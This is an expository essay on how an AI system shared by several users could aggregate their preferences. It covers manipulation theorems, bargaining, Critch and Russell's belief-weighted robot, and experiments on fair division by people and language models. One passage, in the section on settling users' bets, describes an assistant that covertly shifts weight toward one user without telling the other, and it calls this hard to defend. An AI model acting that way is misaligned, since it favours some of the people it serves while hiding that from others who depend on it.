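If each man controls his own reading, nobody reading must rank above the prude reading, as the prude prefers, and the lewd man reading must rank above nobody reading, as the lewd man prefers. But both men prefer the prude reading to the lewd man reading, so weak Pareto completes a cycle. Whatever we choose, we must either override one man's choice about his own reading or accept an outcome that both men like less than an alternative.

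The conflict arises because the men have what *Aggregation* calls *nosy* preferences, which concern what happens to other people. An assistant could ignore such preferences and let each man decide for himself what to read. The lewd man would then read the book, though both men would rather the prude read it. Ignoring every nosy preference would also be wrong, because wanting to keep bomb-making instructions from other people is nosy in the same sense.

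Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people could waive their rights. If the prude refuses to read the book, the lewd man will use his own right and read it, which the prude likes even less than reading it himself. Under Gibbard's rule, the prude therefore waives his right and reads the book. The lewd man keeps his right because using it can't lead to anything worse for him than nobody reading the book.

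This restores unanimity, but *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* (Karni, 1976) shows that people can exploit the rule by lying. In one of Gibbard's examples, Angelina would most like to marry Edwin, then to stay single, and would least like to marry a judge who is willing to have her. Edwin would rather stay single than marry her, but would rather marry her than see her marry the judge. If both tell the truth, both stay single. If Angelina claims that she would rather marry the judge than stay single, the rule makes Edwin waive his right to refuse her. Edwin could respond by falsely claiming that he would rather see her marry the judge than marry her himself. If neither backed down, Angelina would end up with the judge, the worst outcome for both of them.

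### Exaggerating to get a better plan

Angelina's lie is possible because of a general weakness in rules for group decisions. Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that any rule that takes people's rankings and picks a single winner, without using chance, has one of three properties:

- at most two options can ever win,
- one person always gets their favourite among the options that can win, or
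- someone can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

Gibbard's version also covers reports in the form of numbers, so asking for utilities doesn't help.

Under the sum, C can exploit this by exaggerating. If everyone is honest, the assistant picks P and C loses 5 points. If C reports four times the true utilities, the assistant picks R, as it did when we multiplied C's gains by 4, and C's true gain is 30 points. Reporting more than five times the true utilities would make the assistant pick S, C's favourite. But A and B can exaggerate too, and if all three use the same factor, the assistant picks P again.

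Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 prevents this kind of exaggeration but still allows other kinds. With the fallback included, P beat R by only 2.00 to 1.99 on this scale. If C reports a gain of 31 from R instead of 30, R's total rises to about 2.02 and R wins.

Multiplying all of C's gains by 4 doesn't change which option has the highest Nash product, but C can change the result by lying about the fallback. If C falsely claims to have found the cheap direct train from the earlier example, which would make separate travel 25 points better, the assistant picks S instead of R, and C's true gain is 35 instead of 30.

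For this lie to work, C must make the fallback sound more than 24 but less than 35 points better than it is. If C exaggerates too little, R still wins, and if C exaggerates too much, no plan seems to benefit C. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) lists this incentive to exaggerate one's outside option among the unsolved problems of building an AI for several people. The assistant could prevent this particular lie by checking the train fares, but how much C dislikes an early departure would be harder to check.

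Honest reporting is easier to secure when preferences have a simpler structure. Suppose three people share a thermostat. Their ideal temperatures are 19, 21 and 24 degrees, and each likes a setting less the further it is from their ideal. If the assistant sets the average of their requests, the third person can ask for 32 degrees and get exactly 24. If it sets the middle request, asking for 32 changes nothing, because 21 is still in the middle. Asking for less than 21 would only make the room colder, so nobody gains by lying. *Aggregation* uses this kind of restriction on preferences to show how a rule can be immune to misreporting without having a dictator. The restriction can't be used for a choice between cities, because there is no common order of cities that everyone's preferences must follow.

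### Private information and voluntary agreement

When several people lie, they can prevent any agreement, even if each lie would have worked alone. Under the Nash product, A could get Q instead of R by overstating the value of separate travel by 40 points, and C could get S by overstating it by 32 points. If both do this, every plan appears to leave A or C worse off than travelling separately. The assistant then books nothing, although Q, R and S would each leave everyone better off.

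Allowing payments doesn't solve this problem. In 1983 Satterthwaite and the economist Roger Myerson proved a theorem about a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an object. Suppose C holds the last sleeper cabin on the train and A wants to buy it. Each could value it anywhere from 0 to 100 points, with every value equally likely. An efficient arrangement would transfer the cabin whenever it is worth more to A than to C.

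If the assistant asks for both values and sets the price halfway between them, A has a reason to report a low value and C a high one. To remove this incentive, the price A pays must not depend on A's report, and the price C receives must not depend on C's. For example, A could pay the value C reports, while C receives the value A reports. Neither then gains by lying. But if A reports 70 and C reports 40, A pays 40 and C receives 70, so someone else has to supply the other 30. This shortfall averages about 17 points per run of the procedure.

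Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no cleverer scheme avoids the problem. When the possible values overlap in this way, no arrangement can have all of these features:

- it transfers the object exactly when the buyer values it more,
- both people do best by being honest,
- each can expect to do at least as well as by not taking part, and
- nobody outside puts in money.

In the cabin example, the best arrangement without outside money transfers the cabin only when it is worth at least 25 points more to A than to C. This misses about 44% of the worthwhile sales, but those sales would have produced the smallest gains, so the arrangement still achieves about 84% of the possible benefit.

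The theorem depends on the right to refuse. If A and C had to sign up before learning what the cabin was worth to them, or their employer covered the shortfall, an arrangement could transfer the cabin whenever that was worthwhile. A veto protects people from losing, but it also lets them bargain over information only they have, so some deals that would benefit everyone fail.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

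People who report their preferences honestly may also agree on what to do only because they disagree about the facts. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two gentlemen considering a duel. For each, winning is worth 1, no duel 0, and losing (which is fatal) −5. Each is at least 85% sure he will win, so each expects at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from the duel, and both prefer to fight.

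Weak Pareto implies that society should rank the duel above no duel. But one man will win and the other will die, so their utilities will add to −4 whoever wins. If they shared beliefs about the outcome, at least one would refuse.

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called such agreement *spurious unanimity*. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) gives the example of a poor country that could build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some citizens support the bridge because they expect it to sweep away the country's traditional way of life, which they would welcome. Others support it because they expect it to bring a little convenience and leave that way of life alone, as they want. Mongin argues that because their reasons conflict, their agreement gives an outside decision-maker no reason to build the bridge. It gives no reason against building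 it either. Similarly, Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society can't use the men's agreement to justify the duel.

Spurious unanimity undermines Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum, which assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to outcomes. Suppose a chooser uses a single estimate of each duellist's chances and maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. To respect their agreement, the chooser must rank the duel above no duel. But with equal weights, the duel has an expected total of −4 whatever the estimate is. If the chooser adopts the first man's belief that he has an 85% chance of winning, the duel ranks higher only if the second man's utility gets less than about 2.4% of the weight given to the first man's, so the chooser must side almost completely with one of them.

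Mongin proved a general version of this result. When people differ enough in both beliefs and tastes, a chooser who follows expected utility theory and satisfies weak Pareto must adopt either one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. If the chooser must also prefer whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody, the chooser cannot have consistent preferences.

Gilboa and colleagues avoid this result by limiting the kind of agreement that counts. They require society to be indifferent between two options when everyone is indifferent between them and agrees on the probabilities of each option's outcomes. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs. With equal weights in the duel, society gives each man a 50% chance of winning and therefore prefers no duel.

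Averaging probabilities can give the wrong answer when people have private information. Mongin imagines an urn with a few white balls. Suppose 10% of the balls are white, and two people each draw one in private and put it back. Someone who draws a white ball gives only a 10% probability to the total number of white balls drawn being even, because the other person would have to have drawn one too. If both people report 10%, the average is also 10%. But a person reports 10% only after drawing a white ball, so an observer can infer that both did and that the total is certainly 2, an even number. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a similar objection to the 2004 condition, which can require society to accept a judgment that everyone would abandon if they pooled what they knew.

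A shared assistant may be in the observer's position, because it reads messages that the users haven't shown each other. Working out what each user has seen could therefore be better than averaging their beliefs. If the assistant could share this information without betraying a confidence, the users might disagree less.

In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a different test. Everyone must prefer the plan given their own beliefs, and there must be at least one set of probabilities under which everyone would still prefer it. An ordinary exchange passes because each person likes what they receive better than what they give up. The duel fails because no single estimate of the first man's chances makes it attractive to both men.

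### An assistant that settles its users' bets

An assistant that makes plans for people with different beliefs may have a reason to include the kind of bet that this test excludes. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) give an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

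The robot could cut the cake in half, which gives each of them 20. Or they could agree in advance that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green. Based on their own beliefs, each of them then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than they get from half the cake.

No fixed pair of weights leads the robot to follow this second plan. If Alice's share of the total weight is below 1/3, the robot gives Bob the whole cake, whatever its colour. Between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot cuts the cake in half, and above 2/3, it gives Alice the whole cake. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two of these actions tie, and the robot could use the colour to choose between them. But at least one person would still expect no more than 20.

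The weights therefore have to change as the robot learns. Critch and Russell prove that a plan is Pareto efficient by the users' own lights only if, at each step, it maximises

w_A × P_A × E_A + w_B × P_B × E_B

for some starting weights w_A and w_B. Here E_A is how much utility Alice would expect from the robot's action, given her own beliefs and what the robot has seen. P_A is the probability that Alice's original beliefs gave to what the robot has seen so far. E_B and P_B are the same quantities for Bob. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, P_A and P_B would always be equal and the formula would reduce to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

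With equal starting weights, seeing a red cake makes Alice's weight nine times Bob's, because she gave red a probability of 90% and he gave it 10%. The robot then gives her the whole cake. The effect can also build gradually. Suppose the weights again start equal, Alice thinks each day has a 60% chance of rain, and Bob thinks 40%. If it rains on seven of the next ten days, that record is about five times as likely under Alice's beliefs as under Bob's, so her weight becomes about five times his. The robot gives Alice the whole cake whenever her weight is more than twice Bob's, so it would give her all of the next one.

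Besides trusting Alice's forecasts, the robot gives her interests more weight because her forecasts were better. Critch emphasises that this behaviour follows from Pareto efficiency and isn't an assumption. If the robot's plan left out a bet that both users wanted, they could both expect to do better by adding it.

But the agreement to bet is spurious in Mongin's sense. If the chance of a red cake is really *p*, Alice's expected utility from the bet is 30*p* and Bob's is 30(1 − *p*). Cutting the cake in half gives each of them 20, so Alice would prefer the bet only if *p* were above 2/3, and Bob only if it were below 1/3. No value of *p* meets both conditions, so the bet fails the no-betting test. An adviser who knew the real probability would tell at least one of them to refuse.

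The right conclusion for an assistant depends partly on what its users have agreed to. If Alice and Bob know about each other's beliefs and still want the bet, refusing it would be paternalistic, at least when the bet is over a cake. An assistant that infers their beliefs and starts to favour one of them without telling the other is much harder to defend. Predicting the weather well doesn't make someone's needs more important, and the better forecaster in a workplace may be the manager who sees more of the data. Critch assumes that the users know each other's beliefs and have stopped revising them, but he notes this is unrealistic when one user knows the other has seen things the first hasn't. He also warns that users might misreport their beliefs to gain influence.

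Even a user who fully understood the plan may object later. Before the cake arrives, Bob accepts the bet because he expects 27. Once he sees that the cake is red, he knows he will get nothing, and he would rather have half. His tastes haven't changed, but he no longer holds the belief that made the bet attractive. Critch and Russell say that such plans could make negotiations more successful if the parties are still willing to honour them after the bets are settled.

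If Alice and Bob can each insist on an equal split once they see the cake, Bob will do so when it is red and Alice when it is green, so they will always share it and get 20 each. To offer them both an expected 27, the robot would have to refuse when the loser asks for half.

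## Which compromises people judge best

Axioms and thought experiments show what a rule implies, but not whether the people affected would find its decisions fair. Popular support doesn't prove that a rule is right, but users may stop trusting an assistant if most of them think its decisions are unfair. Psychologists and economists have studied what people find fair by asking them to choose for a group. With one set of questions most people choose the product's option, and with another almost nobody does.

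### Three proposals for a health service

Moore, Choi and Levine designed *Intuitions of Compromise* to compare the sum and the product directly. Participants advised an imaginary health department that had three proposals, each affecting three groups of 33 people. Depending on the case, the proposals would shorten the wait for an appointment, shorten the journey to it, make it cheaper or lengthen people's lives. Participants picked the "best compromise". One case was about the cost of a visit:

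| Proposal | Group 1 saves | Group 2 saves | Group 3 saves | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the largest sum and the third has the largest product. In the main experiment, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. The researchers used 18 cases in which the rules gave different results and, for comparison, others in which they gave the same result.

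Some participants also saw charts. In the area chart, the proposal with the largest sum of benefits covers the largest area. In the volume chart, each proposal is a box whose three sides are the three groups' benefits, so the proposal with the largest product is the largest box. Each of four conditions had 102 participants, and each participant judged four cases.

| Help | Product's proposal | Sum's proposal | Remaining proposal | When the rules agree: their shared proposal |
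|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 165 of 216 (76%) | 26 (12%) | 25 (12%) | 97 of 132 (73%) |
| Volume chart | 145 of 216 (67%) | 38 (18%) | 33 (15%) | 85 of 132 (64%) |
| Both charts | 158 of 216 (73%) | 24 (11%) | 34 (16%) | 100 of 132 (76%) |
| No chart | 116 of 216 (54%) | 37 (17%) | 63 (29%) | 56 of 132 (42%) |

The product's proposal won easily in every condition. It did best with the area chart, which makes the sum's proposal look largest, so the charts don't seem to have pushed people towards the rule they illustrated.

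The answers given without charts are harder to interpret. More people chose the proposal that neither rule favoured than the one the sum favoured. People also chose the proposal the product favoured more often when the sum favoured a different one (54%) than when both rules favoured it (42%). Being favoured by a second rule shouldn't make a proposal less attractive, so these participants were probably responding to something else. They may have liked proposals with three equal numbers, which are easy to spot in a list.

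The participants were also a selected group. All lived in the United States and worked on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They first had to pass a test on reading the charts, and only 646 of 3,239 people did. People taking the test were told that a box with two very short sides has little volume even if its third side is long. This may have made the product's logic familiar even to participants who later saw no chart.

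Moore and colleagues gave the same cases to language models that are now several generations old, with written descriptions of the calculations instead of charts. When the two rules disagreed, a 2023 version of GPT-4 chose the proposal with the largest product in 60 to 67 of 72 answers, depending on the description, and never chose the one with the largest sum. When the rules agreed, it chose their shared proposal in only 16 to 26 of 40 answers, although it found the largest sum or product at rates well above chance when asked to.

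### Did participants follow the product?

The main experiment can't separate the product from a version of maximin that breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off groups. When the only possible benefits are 1, 51 and 101, both rules rank all proposals in the same order. For example, a proposal that leaves some group with a benefit of 1 has a product of at most 1 × 101 × 101 = 10,201, while one that gives every group at least 51 has a product of at least 51 × 51 × 51 = 132,651, so both rules rank the second kind higher. Participants who chose the product's proposal might have been following this version of maximin, or just refusing to leave a group with almost nothing.

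A second set of cases drew the benefits at random from 1 to 101, so maximin and the product could favour different options. For example, maximin ranks (40, 40, 40) above (30, 90, 90), while the product gives the second a higher score, 243,000 to 64,000. Moore and colleagues report that people again favoured the product over the sum, and strongly preferred it to maximin where those two disagreed. This is better evidence for the product than the main result is, because it shows people accepting some loss to the worst-off group for a large gain to the others.

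The researchers also tested a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality between the groups. A parameter sets the size of the penalty, from 0 (only the total matters) to 1 (only equality matters). People preferred the proposal with the highest product at most settings, but at 0.2 and 0.3 the two rules led to the same proposal in every case. The answers therefore fit the sum with a penalty at those two settings as well as they fit the product.

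A utilitarian can also accept the participants' answers, because the cases gave benefits in dollars, minutes, days and years, while a utilitarian adds up welfare. Suppose a group's welfare rises with the square root of its savings. In the example above, total welfare is then 21.4 under the equal proposal and 21.1 under the unequal one, so a utilitarian would also choose the equal proposal. Such diminishing returns are more plausible for some benefits than for others. They are a weak explanation for money, since for most people saving $101 on a visit is probably worth nearly twice as much as saving $51. The main results combine all four kinds of benefit, so they don't show whether the preference for equality was stronger where returns diminish faster.

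The product also depends on the baseline from which benefits are measured. If we add 50 to every benefit in the example, the equal proposal becomes (101, 101, 101) and the unequal one (51, 151, 151). The unequal proposal now has the larger product, about 1.16 million compared with 1.03 million, though the differences between the proposals haven't changed. If participants still chose the equal proposal, they would not be multiplying the benefits they were shown. The cases also didn't mention how much each group was already paying. If the first group's visits cost $2 and the others' cost $150, the unequal proposal would look much fairer.

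### How often the two rules disagree

The two rules disagreed in about 17% of the randomly generated cases, but much less often in three existing datasets that Moore and colleagues examined. In the Moral Machine project, which asked people around the world whom a driverless car should save, the rules disagreed in 89 of 12,600 comparisons between countries' preferences, or 0.7%. In a set of judgments about everyday behaviour by people of different backgrounds, they disagreed in 3 of 291. In Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of moral dilemmas with the values that support or oppose each action, they disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694, or 1.5%, although the study reports 15%.

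In one of the dilemmas, Owen wants to send flowers to his friend's girlfriend in the friend's name to patch up their relationship. He should send them according to the product, but not according to the sum. But the parties here are values such as honesty and friendship, which have no fallback and can't refuse a deal, so the result is little evidence of how often a shared assistant would have to choose between the rules. The rules probably differ more often when an assistant's options spread the benefits very unevenly, as the four trip plans do.

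### Needs and tastes

When the product and maximin favor clearly different compromises, people sometimes prefer the maximin one by a wide margin. In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) asked how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados fairly between Jones and Smith. Most respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, who each answered a single problem at the end of their entrance exam.

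In the first version, both men want the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and nothing from an avocado, while Smith's gets 50 from either. The second version uses the same numbers for tastes. Jones will pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith will pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. In the third version, the numbers are what each man believes about the fruit's vitamin content, and nobody knows who is right.

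| Jones gets | Smith gets | Benefit to Jones, Smith | Needs | Tastes | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each fruit | Half of each fruit | 600, 600 | 8% | 9% | 34% |
| 6 grapefruit | The rest | 600, 900 | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | The rest | 800, 800 | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| 9 grapefruit | The rest | 900, 750 | 8% | 24% | 4% |
| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 1,200, 600 | 2% | 35% | 7% |

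The last division has both the largest total and the largest product, if the fallback is no fruit at all. When the fruit met a need, only 2% of 163 people chose that division, and 82% chose to give both men the same amount of the vitamin. Diminishing returns can't easily explain this, because in the family of rules that runs from the sum (α = 0) through the product (α = 1) to maximin, α would have to be nearly 8 for the rule to pick equal amounts from this list. When the numbers described tastes, the division with the largest total and product was the most popular.

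People will give up a lot of benefit to meet needs equally, but not an unlimited amount. In the first problem, equal amounts gave the two men 200 milligrams less in total than the maximum possible. When Yaari and Bar-Hillel reduced Smith's vitamin intake from 50 to 20 milligrams per fruit, this loss rose to 640 milligrams, and 82% of a new group still chose equality. When they reduced his intake to 9.1, equality gave each man 200 milligrams and the loss rose to about 909. Only 38% then chose equality, though no other division was more popular. Far fewer people chose equality after a similar change in tastes. When Smith would pay only 20 cents a pound, 6% chose equal benefits and 47% gave Jones all the grapefruit.

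A rule that uses only the numbers can't reproduce this pattern, because the table is identical for needs and tastes. Answers also changed between two problems that were both about needs and allowed exactly the same combinations of benefits. That change is harder to explain by objecting that willingness to pay doesn't measure welfare, and that the needs and tastes problems were therefore never the same. In the new problem, Yaari and Bar-Hillel changed the biology so that Jones needed a second vitamin, found only in avocados, to use the first, while Smith needed only the second. The share choosing the combination (1,200, 600) rose from 2% to 38%. This combination now gave Jones all the grapefruit, which were useless to Smith, and half the avocados. It may have looked fair because the two men shared equally the only fruit they both wanted.

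A table of gains can therefore leave out something a shared assistant's users care about. If C gains little from plan Q because the early start worsens an illness, people would probably give C's position much more weight than if C just likes to sleep late, even with the same gains.

People disagreed more about whether beliefs should count. About half chose the division in which each man would think he got 800 milligrams, and a third ignored the men's beliefs and divided each fruit equally. In a related problem, two brothers who don't speak inherit $1,000, but one is sure the estate is worth $1,200 and the other is sure it is worth $800. Of 62 respondents, 52% gave each brother $500, and 48% gave them $600 and $400, so that each would believe he had received half. People would therefore be about evenly split over an assistant that makes each user feel fairly treated according to that user's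 own mistaken beliefs.

### Choosing before knowing one's place

In the fruit and health problems, participants had nothing to gain or lose. Economists and political scientists have also studied people who choose a rule for a group they belong to, before they know their own position in it. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) used this set-up to test Rawls's prediction that people would unanimously choose to make the worst-off person as well off as possible.

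Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, describe the full series, with students in the United States, Canada and Poland. Groups of five learned about four principles for choosing among income distributions: the highest minimum income, the highest average, the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, and the highest average with a limit on the gap between rich and poor. The students practised on their own, earning $1 for every $10,000 of yearly income, then discussed which principle to adopt as a group and could propose others. In most groups they had to agree unanimously by secret ballot. The experimenters then drew a distribution that fitted the chosen principle and paid each student according to a randomly assigned income class. If a group couldn't agree, they drew a distribution without regard to any principle. They told the students that the stakes were much higher than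 in the practice rounds.

Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, about three in four chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum. Ten chose the highest average with no guarantee, and one chose the highest minimum. Seven other groups failed to agree, all of them in Poland, where the experimenters stopped at the first deadlock instead of letting the discussion continue.

This counts heavily against maximin, at least as people understand it when discussing incomes. It counts less against Harsanyi, who expected people to maximise average *utility*. If an extra dollar matters most to the poor, a guaranteed minimum can raise average utility while lowering average income. The students were also protecting themselves, since any of them could have ended up at the bottom. One liked the guarantee because "you're not going to walk away empty". Their choice may therefore reflect a wish for insurance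 as much as a view about fairness.

The principle also leaves open its most important number, the guaranteed minimum. In the trip example, plan Q has the highest total if everyone must gain at least 5, R if the minimum is 20, and S if it is 32. Frohlich and Oppenheimer found that groups set quite different minimums. The averages at the three North American universities were between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year, but the average in Warsaw was about $19,700. People in different countries thus agreed on the form of the rule but not on how much it should protect the worst-off.

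Another reason for the students to allow large incomes was that people might work less if the group redistributed too much. That reason doesn't apply to the trip, where A and B don't earn their gains by working harder.

### Dividing money among three people

The experiments in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2004) come closest to the trip in form, because participants chose one of three fixed ways to pay three people. The participants, students in introductory economics classes in Berlin, each chose as if they were person 2, without knowing which of the three people they would turn out to be. The experimenters later formed groups at random and carried out the choice of whoever became person 2.

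In three versions, the sum, the product and maximin each pick a different option. The payments are in German marks, worth about 50 US cents each, and 30 students answered each version.

| Version | Sum's option | Product's option | Maximin's option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 2 gets 12 | (21, 12, 3): 12 students | (17, 12, 4): 5 | (13, 12, 5): 13 |
| Person 2 gets 9 | (21, 9, 3): 12 students | (17, 9, 4): 7 | (13, 9, 5): 11 |
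| Person 2 is the richest | (11, 12, 2): 8 students | (8, 12, 3): 6 | (5, 12, 4): 16 |

Engelmann and Strobel didn't test the product, but we can calculate it from the payments if we assume that everyone gets nothing when no option is chosen. Only 18 of the 90 students chose the option with the highest product, while 32 chose the one with the highest total and 40 chose the one that gave the poorest person the most (maximin). A rule in between can be a reasonable compromise between the two larger groups even though few students would choose it themselves, just as R is nobody's favourite plan.

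The experiment was designed to test inequality aversion, a dislike of gaps between one's payoff and other people's. In one version, person 2 chose among payoffs of (14, 4, 5), (11, 4, 6) and (8, 4, 7) marks, and so was the poorest whichever they picked. Someone who dislikes such gaps should pick the last, but 60% picked the first, which has the largest total. Across all the versions, the total and the smallest payment explained most of the choices, and two well-known measures of inequality added almost nothing to the explanation.

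Critics think that using economics and business students as participants affected this result. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt replied in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences* (2005) that these students had chosen a subject in which they learn from the first semester that efficiency is desirable. In their own experiments, people who weren't economists cared much less about the total. An assistant used by a finance department might therefore face different expectations from one used by a family.

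Self-interest had a limited effect on students' choices. In one version, (16, 7, 5) was better for persons 1 and 3 than (10, 9, 1), but gave person 2 two fewer marks. Of 30 students, 23 chose it anyway. Knowing their role in advance didn't change students' choices much either. In two versions, the number choosing the largest total fell by about a sixth, which could be due to chance. But the sums were small, and people may be less generous when a decision affects their holiday or their health.

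### Goods that nobody can split

A hotel room can't be divided as easily as money or fruit. Economists often judge a division of such goods by whether it is envy-free, meaning that nobody, judging only by their own tastes, prefers another person's share to their own. Suppose A values a room with a sea view at 90 and a quiet one at 40, while C values them at 45 and 50. If A gets the sea view and C gets the quiet room, neither wants to swap, so the division is envy-free. But it isn't equitable, because A's utility is 90 and C's is only 50.

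*Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly* (Herreiner and Puppe, 2007) used a questionnaire to compare envy-freeness, where nobody prefers someone else's share, with the sum, maximin and inequality aversion. The respondents were economics students in their first two years, law students, and advanced economics students who knew something about theories of fairness. Herreiner and Puppe also had people bargain freely over how to divide goods. *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems* reports that comparisons between people's well-being mattered more than envy-freeness.

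For the two hotel rooms, this means C may care more that A is happier than about whether C would want to swap. It is also a problem for those who defend the product on the grounds that it doesn't need a common unit. If people negotiating face to face compare their well-being anyway, an assistant that avoids the comparison may leave out something they consider central to a fair result.

Ideas about a fair division also vary across countries. In *Allocating an indivisible good*, Schokkaert, Devooght and colleagues (2007) surveyed students in Belgium, Burkina Faso and Indonesia about who should receive such a good. The Belgian students were most in favour of equal resources. Students in Burkina Faso gave a lot of weight to people's innate abilities, and those in Indonesia focused on what people had produced. An assistant that records only how much each person would gain leaves out all of these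 considerations.

### Do people imagine an agreement?

Moore and colleagues treat the preference for the product as evidence that people have contractualist intuitions. They don't think participants were multiplying in their heads, and they leave open how people reach their answers. They take one possible explanation from earlier work by Levine and others, which suggests that much of our moral thinking relies on imagining roughly what everyone would agree to. Psychologists call this *virtual bargaining*.

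The health-service experiment can't distinguish this from a simple preference for equality, because every group had the same fallback and so bargaining power couldn't affect the answers. To separate the two, a study would have to change what people could get by refusing a deal while keeping everything else the same. C's cheap direct train, which moved the product's choice from R to S, is such a change. A utilitarian would rank the four plans as before, while a bargainer would expect C to get a better deal. If people who heard about the train also moved towards S, that would suggest they were imagining a negotiation.

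The fruit problems offer a partial test. Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked some respondents how they would divide the fruit, and others how Jones and Smith would divide it if both wanted to be just. The two groups gave almost the same answers. Respondents can evidently imagine an agreement, but they may just be imagining that Jones and Smith accept the respondents' own view of fairness.

When the fruit met a need, this imagined agreement was nothing like the result of hard bargaining. If both men get nothing without a deal, a Nash bargain gives Jones 12 grapefruit, a division only 2% of respondents chose. If each would otherwise get half of everything, it gives him 9, which 8% chose. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which compares each person's gain with the best that person could get, picks the popular equal division in the first problem. But it does not adjust when Smith's body absorbs less of the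 vitamin, and only 7% chose its division in that case.

For tastes, 59% of respondents chose one of the two Nash bargains. People may therefore think bargaining is a fair way to settle who gets what they like, but not who gets what they need. If so, an assistant that uses the Nash product to choose restaurants and hotel rooms would match many users' intuitions, but would shock them if it divided medicine or sick leave that way.

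### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which options researchers offered. The table shows how the same three rules did when participants chose from different lists. For the health service, "maximin" includes breaking ties by comparing the next worst-off group.

| Choice | Sum's option | Product's option | Maximin's option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health service, no chart | 17% | 54% | 54% (same as the product's) |
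| Fruit as a need | 2% | 2% (same as the sum's) | 82% |
| Fruit as a taste | 35% | 35% (same as the sum's) | 28% |
| Money for three people, three versions combined | 36% | 20% | 44% |

On these lists, the product won a majority only where maximin picked the same option. The health-service cases with random benefits are the main evidence that people like the product for itself, but they are also worded differently from the others. Unlike asking what is just or which payment to make, asking for the "best compromise" suggests that everyone should give something up. An assistant that describes its task as finding a compromise may therefore lead its users to expect something like R.

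The size of the stakes probably matters too. In the first money problem, moving from the option with the largest sum to the one maximin selects took 8 marks from the richest person and gave the poorest 2 marks, or about a dollar. Many people may consider that a poor trade even if they care about poverty. The same ratio could look acceptable if the poorest person's gain determined whether they got home that night or slept at the station.

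Most of the studies also stopped people from inventing a better option. Respondents to the fruit problems could write in their own division but hardly ever did, except once, when Yaari and Bar-Hillel accidentally gave an inappropriate list and most respondents proposed a division that wasn't on it. A group that can talk has even more freedom. Two of the Maryland groups tied the guaranteed minimum to the average income in a complicated way instead of naming a fixed sum. Colleagues planning a trip might likewise ask the assistant to book P this time and let C choose the next destination, instead of just choosing among P, Q, R and S.

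None of these experiments asked people how an AI should decide among its own users. Participants who advised a health department or chose payments for strangers had no continuing relationship with the people affected, whereas colleagues who share an AI keep working together after one of them loses. Users also usually know which outcome favors them. C can support a rule before the first booking, as the students did when they chose a guaranteed minimum, but feel differently about it after losing three times in a row.

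## How language models divide benefits among other people

Researchers have tested language models on similar problems. In most of these tests, the prompt lists how much each of several people values each of several goods, and the model, which has no stake in the result, recommends who should get what. A shared assistant has a harder job because it must work out what its users want from their own descriptions, but the tests help to show which rule a model follows once those wishes are known.

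### Equal shares and envy

The division of the two hotel rooms was envy-free but not *equitable*. An equitable division makes everyone's utility from their own share as equal as possible. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) distinguishes envy-freeness from equitability with a small example in which A values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, while C values them at 35, 40 and 25.

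| A gets | C gets | Utility of A, C | What the division achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good 1 | Good 2 | 45, 40 | Envy-free |
| Good 3 | Good 1 | 35, 35 | Exactly equal |
| Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | 45, 65 | Maximin |
| Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | 80, 40 | Largest total |

The equal division isn't envy-free, because A would rather have C's good. The envy-free division gives each person their favourite but leaves good 3 unused. No division that hands out all three goods is envy-free.

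Both people would be better off under any of the other three divisions than under the equal one, so the equal division fails even the weak Pareto condition. If the fallback is that nobody gets anything, the division with the largest sum also has the largest Nash product, 80 × 40 = 3,200. A model that avoids the equal division is therefore not necessarily utilitarian.

Envy-freeness also matters less for the trip than for goods, because the three colleagues all get the same plan and nobody can envy another person's share. They can still compare how much each of them gains, and those gains are equal under plan S.

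### Ten problems, four models

Hosseini and Khanna took ten problems from Herreiner and Puppe's questionnaire, which also provided human answers for comparison. Each problem has three to six goods, and some also include money. The researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B for the fairest division 100 times per problem. The companies have since replaced all four models. The table shows how often the answers met each standard, and one answer can meet several.

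| | Largest total | Envy-free | Maximin | As equal as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 44% | 34% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 41% | 33% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 51% | 24% | 8% |
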